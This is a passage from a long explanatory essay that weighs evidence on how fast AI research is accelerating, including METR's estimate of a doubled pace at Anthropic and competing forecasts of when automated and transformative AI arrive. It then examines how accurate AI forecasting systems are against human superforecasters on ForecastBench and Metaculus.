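Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, but readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of data they can't see. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly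 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team about the details, although the group believed the rate had doubled. METR accepts access to AI companies' models but takes no payment from them.

### From a doubled pace to 2027

Five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues released a forecast that SAR is likely in 2027 and that TED-AI has a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This follows if progress is 1.9 times as fast overall and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7.

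This was much more than they had expected. In August, Kokotajlo had the most aggressive forecast of the group, and his version of the model put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at less than 4%. He had also given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues then dated SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
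| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The five dates agree quite well, but they are not independent forecasts, because most of them extrapolate from what happened at Anthropic over about a year. If that year was unusual, those forecasts will all be too early.

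The February date deserves the least trust. The forecasters ran their model with many different settings and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. This is reasonable if the model is sound and only its settings were off. But the forecasters had considered the runs they kept very unlikely, which may mean that the model itself is wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later. They looked into why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

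In the typical surviving run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's by September 2026. The evidence for this is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues note Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April. But AI models designed useless tests for METR, which suggests weaker research taste.

METR's uncertainty also matters more than the headlines suggest. At the bottom of its range, 1.3 times the old rate, the same 80% share would mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.24. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. So that result would not surprise him, and would give little reason to move SAR to 2027.

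Estimating the chance of TED-AI before 2028 requires a further assumption about how soon it would follow SAR. Suppose one of the forecasters gives SAR a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance. Since TED-AI should not come first, she must think that if SAR arrives by then, there is a two-thirds chance that TED-AI will too. She therefore expects AI to go from running a laboratory to outperforming top lawyers, doctors and diplomats within months.

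### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but by 22 November he had become less comfortable with that position, partly because of computing power. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power for *training*, but Tadepalli notes that it did not rule out faster growth in computing power for *experiments*. He thinks Anthropic would have been foolish not to increase computing power for experiments, because researchers who get more done with AI can make use of more experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth of computing power for experiments speeds up progress 1.24-fold, with no extra help from AI.

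If Tadepalli is right, credit is hard to divide between AI and the extra experiments, since AI may be why the experiments were worth buying. The distinction still matters for dating superintelligence, because Anthropic can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, whereas faster growth in chips requires new spending every year.

He also doubts the reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as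 fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

There is plenty of other evidence that people overrate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who reported a median threefold speed-up but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about earlier research in which people had overestimated the benefit. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for drawing conclusions from a small staff survey. Anthropic's researchers also said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted the figure and thought AI's help was probably too small to explain how good the model was.

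METR called the Slack polls very weak evidence and did not rely heavily on them. It based its estimate that progress has doubled mainly on benchmark scores and on records that Anthropic redacted. The polls still matter because Tadepalli and others had used them to explain how AI could have caused the whole acceleration.

The OpenAI survey probably understates AI's total effect, because it compared the latest AI with an older one that was already useful. It also covers a different company. Tadepalli himself expects the true effect to be larger than 1.12. Multiplying 1.12 by the 1.24 from extra experiments gives about 1.4, which is within the range METR considered plausible but below the interval for the benchmark scores. His two explanations therefore don't account for all of the measured acceleration, unless experiments grew even faster than he supposes.

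Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's progress as a reason for doubt. Its new Gemini models have caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on public tests, although people thought DeepMind had weaker AI for internal use. If better internal AI were decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. The comparison is weak evidence, because all three companies keep their best models to themselves for a while, and he accepts that DeepMind may still be behind internally.

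### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if AI doubled the pace of research, the pace might not rise further. Suppose superintelligence requires another ten years of progress at the old rate. At double that rate, it would take five years, but if the pace then kept doubling every year, it would take a little over two. METR's figure for the present pace is compatible with both scenarios.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out which is more likely. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate *without* any increase in human staff or chips, and multiply three numbers to find out:

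return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1. They set the first, the return to research, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the resources that companies spend on research have both grown about threefold a year. They set the third at 6.5, based on the past relationship between ECI scores and computing power. The second therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index.

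Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear effect on engineers' productivity when it came out in February 2025. If AI had since made research four times as productive, as the Anthropic survey suggested, each point would have raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The authors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. On this evidence, published in September 2026, the loop was not yet sustaining itself.

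The result is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends on uncertain growth rates. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year when all parts of the training process are included. If research resources still grew threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues think resources have probably grown faster than threefold in recent months, because OpenAI reported a 100-fold increase in the share of its research computing spent on AI coding. Faster growth in resources would raise the threshold again.

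The average since early 2025 may also hide a recent rise. The Indian Express reports that the twelvefold speed-up in October was double what Anthropic's staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If the reports were accurate and applied to all research, that doubling would exceed the 15% threshold as long as the new model scored less than about five points higher. Neither condition is safe to assume, but Cunningham and colleagues agree that each point is probably worth more than it used to be. Lifland and colleagues start from the same observation, extrapolate AI's help per ECI point and arrive at SAR in 2027. The two groups disagree more about how fast the help per point is rising than about its level in September.

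### The assumption behind 2027 and the 2040s

Tadepalli's most important objection is that faster AI research is not evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI, and this would hold even if METR were exactly right. METR measured how fast Anthropic is improving AI at well-specified tasks, which include much of what AI researchers do. The AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more of the same research. People who expect superintelligence much later often dispute this, because they think AI will need data from other fields that it can't produce by itself. Tadepalli finds their argument plausible, though he has not studied it closely.

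Coding and mathematics suit the loop unusually well because a computer can check millions of attempts a day. Medicine and diplomacy are wicked learning environments for AI as much as for people. A doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked, and a diplomat may never find out whether another approach would have prevented a war.

Cunningham and colleagues' model has room for this possibility. They separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Let s be the percentage change in how strongly better algorithms improve broad capabilities, for each 1% rise in A. Progress in broad capabilities accelerates only if

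E + s > 1

If E is 1.3 and s is zero, algorithms and broad capabilities accelerate together. If s is −0.5, E + s is 0.8, and each doubling of A makes algorithms improve 23% faster but broad capabilities improve 13% more slowly. A company could then have an explosion in AI research while its models improved more and more slowly at medicine or management.

The next table shows how much depends on this. Its illustrative assumptions are that SAR arrives at the end of 2027, that TED-AI requires another 15 years of work at today's pace, and that automated researchers do their share of that work 20 times as fast.

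| Share of the work that AI research can't speed up | Time from SAR to TED-AI | Date of TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 10% | 2.2 years | Early 2030 |
| A third | 5.5 years | Mid-2033 |
| All of it | 15 years | End of 2042 |

Someone can therefore accept everything METR found, agree with the AI Futures Project about SAR, and still expect TED-AI in the 2040s. The two forecasts differ over whether AI research, done on computers, is enough to make AI expert at everything else.

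The best argument for the assumption is that automated researchers could work on the shortage of data directly. People become good doctors after seeing a few thousand patients, so it must be possible to learn medicine from far less data than today's AI uses. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a system trained for narrow research might discover how to do this, and broad progress could then speed up suddenly. But human doctors also learn from colleagues, patients and their own mistakes, so an AI that learned as efficiently would still need access to a hospital.

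Evidence of faster AI research should still bring the later dates forward somewhat. If SAR arrives five years earlier than a forecaster expected, TED-AI should also come about five years earlier, even if she hasn't changed her estimate of how long the last step will take. She has no reason to shorten that estimate too until AI improves quickly at work that is hard to grade.

Premise 3 is strongest here. Nobody has measured s, so choosing a row of the table requires judgement, however elaborate the model that turns the choice into a date. Companies could narrow the disagreement by tracking how much each algorithmic improvement helps with hard-to-mark work in medicine, law or management, as well as with code.

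## How accurate AI forecasters are

If dating superintelligence comes down to judgement, AI might be able to judge better than people. In 2024 the best human forecasters clearly beat the best AI ones. By the summer of 2026 the two were roughly level, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

### How a forecasting system works

Most AI forecasters use the same language models as chatbots, plus software that makes the model research a question before answering it. One such question might be whether a government will lose an election in March.

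According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi AI's forecasting system turns a question into smaller questions and search queries, collects recent information, and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. For an election, the smaller questions might include who leads the polls, how often governments in this position lose, and whether anyone might postpone the vote.

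Murphy's (2026) forecasting system, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, works in a loop of up to ten steps. At each step the language model chooses an action, such as searching the web or looking up a share price. It also keeps a short record of its current probability, its confidence, the evidence on each side and the open questions that guide its next search. Keeping this record improved the forecasts of two language models but not those of a third, and Murphy doesn't know why.

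Murphy also gives the model a starting point. If people are already betting on the question, this is the market price. For questions about statistics, it is a base rate, meaning how often similar questions have resolved "yes". The market price helped substantially, but the base rate made almost no difference because the system found better data by searching.

In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters to find out where the Pope was going.

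The developer then runs the whole process several times, because different searches turn up different evidence. On one question, five runs of Murphy's system gave probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.20. Averaging them is bound to help, in the following sense. If the runs give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and p̄ is their average, then

Brier score of p̄ = average Brier score of the runs − variance of the runs

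A standard deviation of 0.20 is a variance of 0.04, so the average of the runs' forecasts scores 0.04 better than the runs' average score, whatever the outcome. It may still score worse than the best run, but nobody knows in advance which run that will be.

Some developers use several companies' language models for these runs, because models with different training are less likely to share a mistake. Cassi's system then has another model read all the reasoning and produce the final forecast. Murphy tried a similar method and found it worked worse than a simple average.

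The last step corrects habitual errors. Platt scaling, the usual method, turns a forecast p into

p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b))

The developer chooses a and b to fit questions that have resolved. If a is below 1, the formula moves extreme forecasts towards 50%, and if b is negative, it lowers every forecast. When b is zero, this is the formula forecasting teams use to push a group's average away from 50%.

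Suppose a system is overconfident and also expects too many things to happen. Its 90% forecasts come true 83% of the time, and its 50% forecasts come true 45% of the time. Setting a to 0.8 and b to −0.2 corrects both errors. The same setting raises a 10% forecast to 12%.

Recalibration can't help a system that is already well calibrated, and Murphy found no clear benefit for his best model. When Metaculus recalibrated its bots' forecasts from two earlier seasons, their Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016, which is small but larger than the gaps that now separate the leading forecasters.

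### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which software generates from statistics such as share prices, economic indicators and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and are often about one-off events. Both halves count equally towards the overall score.

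In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system had also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The p-value for Cassi's overall result was 0.41. If its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15.

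A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can also produce one. ForecastBench has many AI forecasts but few human ones. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed analysis by a pseudonymous author, reports that 39 superforecasters took part only once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, only 57 of the market questions they forecast had resolved.

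AI systems have since answered different questions from the superforecasters, so the institute compares both with the market. It subtracts the market's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's, to adjust for the question's difficulty. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.100, so they beat the market by 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on a different, later set of questions.

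Dominus also gives a margin of error for each result. If the two results are independent, the true difference on market questions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. The superforecasters' advantage over the market is 0.017. So the data are consistent with Cassi's system being as accurate as the superforecasters, but also with it being clearly worse than them and only about as good as the market.

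Comparing published scores from different months can also be misleading. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to about 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Newer questions were harder for the market to predict, and the institute rescales everyone's index to match.

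Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has objected to the comparison several times. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company's staff complain that the superforecasters had many questions and little time, and did not work in teams. About eight people answered each question on average, while a basic order from the company uses at least sixteen, who discuss and revise their forecasts. The staff also point out that developers now know what kinds of dataset questions to expect, which the superforecasters did not.

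Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but its point about teams is strong. The Good Judgment Project found that working together made superforecasters considerably more accurate. ForecastBench therefore compares AI with superforecasters working below their best.

The complaint about dataset questions is weaker now that an AI system leads on market questions too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, argues that some market questions are really dataset questions. One was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Sports statistics help a lot with that question, but no database contains the answer in advance, and human forecasters also start from statistics when they have them.

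The institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and that the results fit better with AI matching the human forecasters than with AI beating them. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results from it yet.

### Whether the systems copy the market

AI systems on ForecastBench have access to the market price on market questions, so a system could score well by repeating it. Good Judgment cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

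Dominus found that a forecaster who always copied the price from the prompt would have scored 70.9 on the index in August 2026. The institute's own simple AI forecasters averaged about 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, still less than copying would have scored.

Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was clearly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. This supports the critics for most of the field. But copying doesn't explain Cassi's score of about 76.6. Even copying the market price from the day the forecast was due, ten days after the price in the prompt, would have scored only 72.3. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one justified a forecast by writing that the market's 36% seemed about right.

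Murphy found much the same in a separate test on 200 market questions. His system, Cassi's and two others had all seen the market price, and none did significantly better than repeating it. On dataset questions, which had no market price, his system clearly beat a forecaster that always gave the base rate.

Beating the market by a wide margin is hard for anybody on these questions. On half of them, the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so little uncertainty remains. Good Judgment claims that superforecasters do this regularly on interest rates, and cites the US Federal Reserve's cut in September 2025, which superforecasters gave a 100% chance and markets a chance in the low nineties. At 92%, the market's Brier score would have been 0.0064, only slightly worse than the superforecasters' perfect 0. If the Fed had not cut rates, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the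 worst possible score.

The company also describes a test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI system only matched the market in predicting the Federal Reserve's decisions. The system had relied heavily on websites that track market expectations. A system that uses the market and other sources sensibly may be good enough for practical purposes, but it is less useful where no market exists or the market is badly informed.

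### Metaculus's professionals against the bots

Metaculus's tournaments avoid several of these problems. In each one, ten professionals, chosen for their records on the site, answer new questions at about the same time as AI bots. In spring 2026 the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots could not see.

Metaculus combines the professionals into one team and the best ten bots into another. It picks those bots by their results on *other* questions, so a bot can't join the team through lucky guesses on the questions that decide the match. On a question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is

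100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of 75% and the professionals gave it 80%, the bots score about −6.5. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores in the second column of this table. The last column converts them into the probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome, as a share of the professionals' probability.

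| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically significant? | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 99.7% |

The professionals have won every time, but their latest lead could easily be due to chance. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur 93.5% of the time. The spring result was not significant, but its 95% interval, from −4.9 to 2.4, is evidence against a gap like those of early 2025, which would fall well outside it.

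The bots' apparent decline between 2024 and mid-2025 may have been noise, since each season's margin of error was about ten points either way. The improvement since then is too large to be noise. Bot makers have better language models, and Metaculus's own simple bots, which once finished near the top, now lose to bots with more elaborate research software.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots in the summer. Four professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals because the weak bots made its forecasts worse.

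These matches avoid most of the problems Good Judgment raised about ForecastBench, because the humans are current, experienced and able to talk to each other. However, the humans probably used AI, since Telling the Future reports that top forecasters already use it to find information and check their analysis. The closest available comparison is therefore between bots working alone and experts who may have had help from AI.

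### Contests with hundreds of entrants

The result that attracted the most attention came from another Metaculus contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to humans and bots. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. In the spring, humans had taken the first two places and Preseen's AI the third.

Jeffrey Liang built the winning AI forecaster in less than 150 hours, with a couple of thousand dollars of computing power and data. He beat four companies that had together raised more than $15 million. Either a good language model matters much more than the software around it, or luck strongly affected the ranking.

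Luck must have played some part, because a Cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of people and bots enter. The winner is likely to be both skilled and lucky. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called the spring contest a statistical dead heat for this reason. The human entrants were also not necessarily the best in the world, and *Telling the Future* compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

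ForecastBench has the same problem on a bigger scale. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a panellist who warned that, with enough AI systems in the test, one would eventually beat the human score by chance. In Dominus's figures, about 90 of the 527 forecasters scored close enough to the market price that they may have been just as accurate. If they all were, about two would have seemed significantly better than the market by luck, and exactly two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

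Dominus argues that these two should be judged without a penalty for the other 525 tests, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were always going to be the human standard, but too generous for Cassi's system. The institute had singled out that system because it was top of the same leaderboard, so its position may still be due to luck, despite the earlier announcement.

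Reported profits are subject to the same kind of selection. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. But Kalshi has many traders, and we hear about the ones who did best. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, reported a smaller gain of 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000, but that record is too short to infer much about skill.

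Good results across several different contests are harder to attribute to luck. Bots matched the professionals on questions that weren't used to choose the team, and other bots took three of the top five places in the Cup. Luck could more easily explain who came first than why so many bots are now near the top.

### Answers that leak into tests on past events

Waiting for events is slow, so developers also test their systems on questions whose answers are already known, a method called backtesting. For example, they ask a system to forecast an election from last October using only information from before the vote. They can test a new version on thousands of questions in a day, which gives them the fast feedback that human forecasters of rare events never get.

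An AI forecaster tested on past events may already have access to the answer. The answer may be in the language model's training data, or a search may return an article written after the event. Even a page with an early date can contain a later update. Instructing the model to ignore later information does not reliably solve the problem.

To keep out later information, Murphy used models whose training data ended before the forecast dates, limited searches by date, used a second language model to remove results that revealed later events, and blocked the websites that would settle the question. An audit still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining search results. If leaks are independent, a run that retrieves twenty results has about a 26% chance of including at least one leak. Many leaks will not reveal the answer, but the best systems are now so close in accuracy that a few leaks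 could change their ranking.

In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues claimed that their system forecast better than a human crowd. On 177 past Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score of 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). But they applied Platt scaling, which recalibrates probabilities, only to the system's forecasts. Without it, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Critics also found ways that later information could have reached the system, and an informal test on other questions did not reproduce the result.

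Leakage can't explain the Metaculus or ForecastBench results, because forecasters submit their answers before the events happen. But leakage is a reason to give little weight to a company's claim of superhuman accuracy on past events unless the company's system has also done well in live contests.

### People with an AI assistant

AI can also help forecasters without replacing them. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, including Tetlock, gave 991 people forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Some had GPT-4 Turbo, told to follow the methods of superforecasters. Others had the same model, told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that did not offer forecasts.

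People with either version of the better model were 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group. Surprisingly, the deliberately poor assistant helped about as much as the good one. Perhaps people ignored its bad advice but still benefited from talking the question through, or perhaps the instructions did not make a capable model as bad as the researchers intended.

One unusual question had a large effect on the comparison. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by about 40% and the poor one by about 30%. But the researchers ran this analysis only after seeing the results, and a finding that changes so much when one question is removed needs to be replicated.

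The experiment compared people who had different assistants, so it does not show that people add anything to a good AI forecaster. But its assistants are several generations old, so the finding probably understates what a forecaster can now get from AI. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast by human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes about a week, whereas FutureSearch's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. The price of one human forecast would therefore cover hundreds of AI forecasts.

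### No record over years

All of this evidence comes from short-range questions. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months, and professionals and bots compete on questions that resolve within a season or soon after. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but most of those that have resolved were short-range. No AI forecaster has a track record spanning years, because competent ones have not existed long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage on questions that take years to resolve, although he can't test this properly either.

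AI forecasters have also done worse on conditional questions, which matter for superintelligence because many timelines are conditional, for instance on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

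Like human forecasters, AI forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, human and AI superforecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and by September it seemed to have solved one. The institute's experts said that telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because the system just raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would lead to.

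A slightly longer test will begin in early 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites AI systems to compete with people on about 35 questions that will resolve by the end of that year. To test forecasts that span decades without waiting, researchers would need a model that knew nothing about recent events. For example, they could train one only on text from before 1998 and give it the questions about nuclear weapons that Tetlock's experts answered in 1997. But most of the text that today's models learn from was written later, so such a model would be much weaker, and its failure would reveal little about today's models.

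## Whether human failure argues for or against forecasting with AI

AI forecasters have no decades-long track record, so whether to trust them on superintelligence depends on why people forecast badly and whether AI would fail for the same reasons.

People draw opposite conclusions from the human record. The argument for using AI is:

1. People forecast badly because they are biased and inconsistent and can read only a little of the evidence.
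2. AI can be less biased and more consistent, and it can read far more.
3. So the poor human record is a reason to forecast with AI.

The argument against is:

1. People forecast badly because today's evidence does not settle what will happen, and because they never get the feedback that would teach them to do better.
2. AI has the same evidence and the same lack of feedback.
3. So AI will forecast badly too, and more people may believe it.

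*Telling the Future* makes a version of the first argument. It rejects its author's earlier view that good forecasting depends on a feel for how things tend to go, which people get from living and AI lacks. It argues instead that people often use judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, whereas AI can do the analysis and look up a base rate for almost every step. It acknowledges that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability.

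Narayanan and Kapoor hold a version of the second. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their reason for doubting that AI will beat trained people at forecasting elections: they think such events have a high "irreducible error" and that trained people are already close to that limit. The same essay supports the worry about persuasion. Its author expects people to accept an "11%" from a machine, though they often dismiss the same number from a human forecaster as falsely precise.

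Recent tournaments don't settle the matter. If AI matches the best human forecasters, it may have reached the limit that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, or it may be on its way to surpassing people. According to the essay, the answer should be clear within about two years, but it would apply only to events such as elections and wars a few months away.

### Bias, information and noise

The two arguments seem to conflict because each rests on a single explanation for human failure. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, developed a statistical model that separates several causes. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the extent to which forecasts rise and fall with what happens. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to what happens.

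They illustrate information, bias and noise with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. If she knows nothing else, she should say 25%. If she sees the first toss, she will say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail, and this variation is information. If she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 36%, which is bias. If she sees the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, she will again say 50% or 0%, but now the variation is noise.

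In this game, the parts combine simply:

expected Brier score = uncertainty + bias² + noise − information

Uncertainty here is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875.

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Sees the first toss | 0.125 |
| Knows nothing and says 25% | 0.188 |
| Knows nothing and thinks the coin favours heads | 0.200 |
| Relies on an unrelated toss | 0.250 |

The forecaster who relies on an irrelevant clue would have done better to ignore it.

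The researchers can't see which clues a forecaster used in a real tournament, so they estimate the three parts from many people's forecasts on many questions. They applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The table shows how much each part reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the weaker group's score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
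|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals against untrained ones | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained teams against trained individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

About half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals came from less noise, a third from less bias and a sixth from more information. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to reduce bias and had thought superforecasters were unusually perceptive readers of the news.

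The model uses "noise" more broadly than usual to include overconfidence, because random errors push forecasts too close to 0% or 100%. The researchers were almost sure that superforecasters were less noisy than untrained individuals, but gave only a 90% probability that they were less biased.

These results favour the first argument, since a machine might well improve consistency. They also count against the idea that trained people are near the limit, because even superforecasters had about a quarter as much noise as untrained individuals. But Satopää and colleagues included only questions that stayed open for 180 days or less. They also point out that bias and noise are hard, perhaps impossible, to tell apart in forecasts of a single event, and the arrival of superintelligence is a single event.

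### What AI could remove

Suppose a forecaster answers many yes-or-no questions, of which 30% resolve "yes". Her probabilities are ten percentage points too high on average, and noise in them adds 0.05 to her score. She has useful evidence about the near future but hardly any about the distant future. An AI has the same information but not her bias or noise.

| | Near future | Distant future |
|---|---|---|
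| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Bias² | + 0.01 | + 0.01 |
| Noise | + 0.05 | + 0.05 |
| Information | − 0.10 | − 0.01 |
| **Her score** | **0.17** | **0.26** |
| **The AI's score** | **0.11** | **0.20** |
| Always saying 30% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The AI's score is 0.06 better than hers in both cases, but on the distant questions it barely beats someone who gives the same answer every time. So the first argument is right that AI would improve on her forecasts, but it still couldn't predict the distant future well, which supports the second argument. Reading more would help the AI only if the texts contained evidence that she had missed.

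The improvement is still worth having. The forecaster would have done better by repeating the base rate than by using her own judgement, and a government that relied on her would have been acting largely on noise. For superintelligence, however, nobody knows the base rate. An AI can't remove a bias of ten points unless there is evidence that the forecasts are ten points too high.

### Formulas against clinicians

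Psychologists had a similar argument about machines and judgement long before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as which prisoners would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in nearly every study. Later reviews confirmed the result, though the formulas' average advantage was modest. It was about 10% in a 2000 review of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues, which Kahneman and Klein cite, and about 13% in a 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues.

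An experiment Lewis Goldberg published in 1970 shows how noise contributes to this. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, not to the correct diagnoses. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each formula used only the clinician's own rules but applied them the same way every time.

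The comparison with AI is imperfect, partly because language models are less consistent than formulas. Five runs of Murphy's forecasting system gave quite different probabilities for the same question. A trend line fitted to METR's time horizons is closer to the formulas Meehl had in mind than a chatbot is.

Meehl's formulas also came from fields with many past cases. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that a formula's weights need not be precise, and that giving every cue the same weight often works well. But forecasters still have to know which cues matter. Researchers could check that earlier convictions predict later ones, but no one has been able to check whether benchmark scores predict superintelligence.

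Meehl allowed one exception. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, anybody who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Language models have an advantage here because they can read about such facts. The danger is that forecasters see exceptions everywhere and overrule the formula too often. People who expect automated research to make AI progress much faster than the trend are claiming such an exception. They may be right, but the clinicians who overruled formulas also thought they had good reasons.

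### Why distant dates are harder for AI

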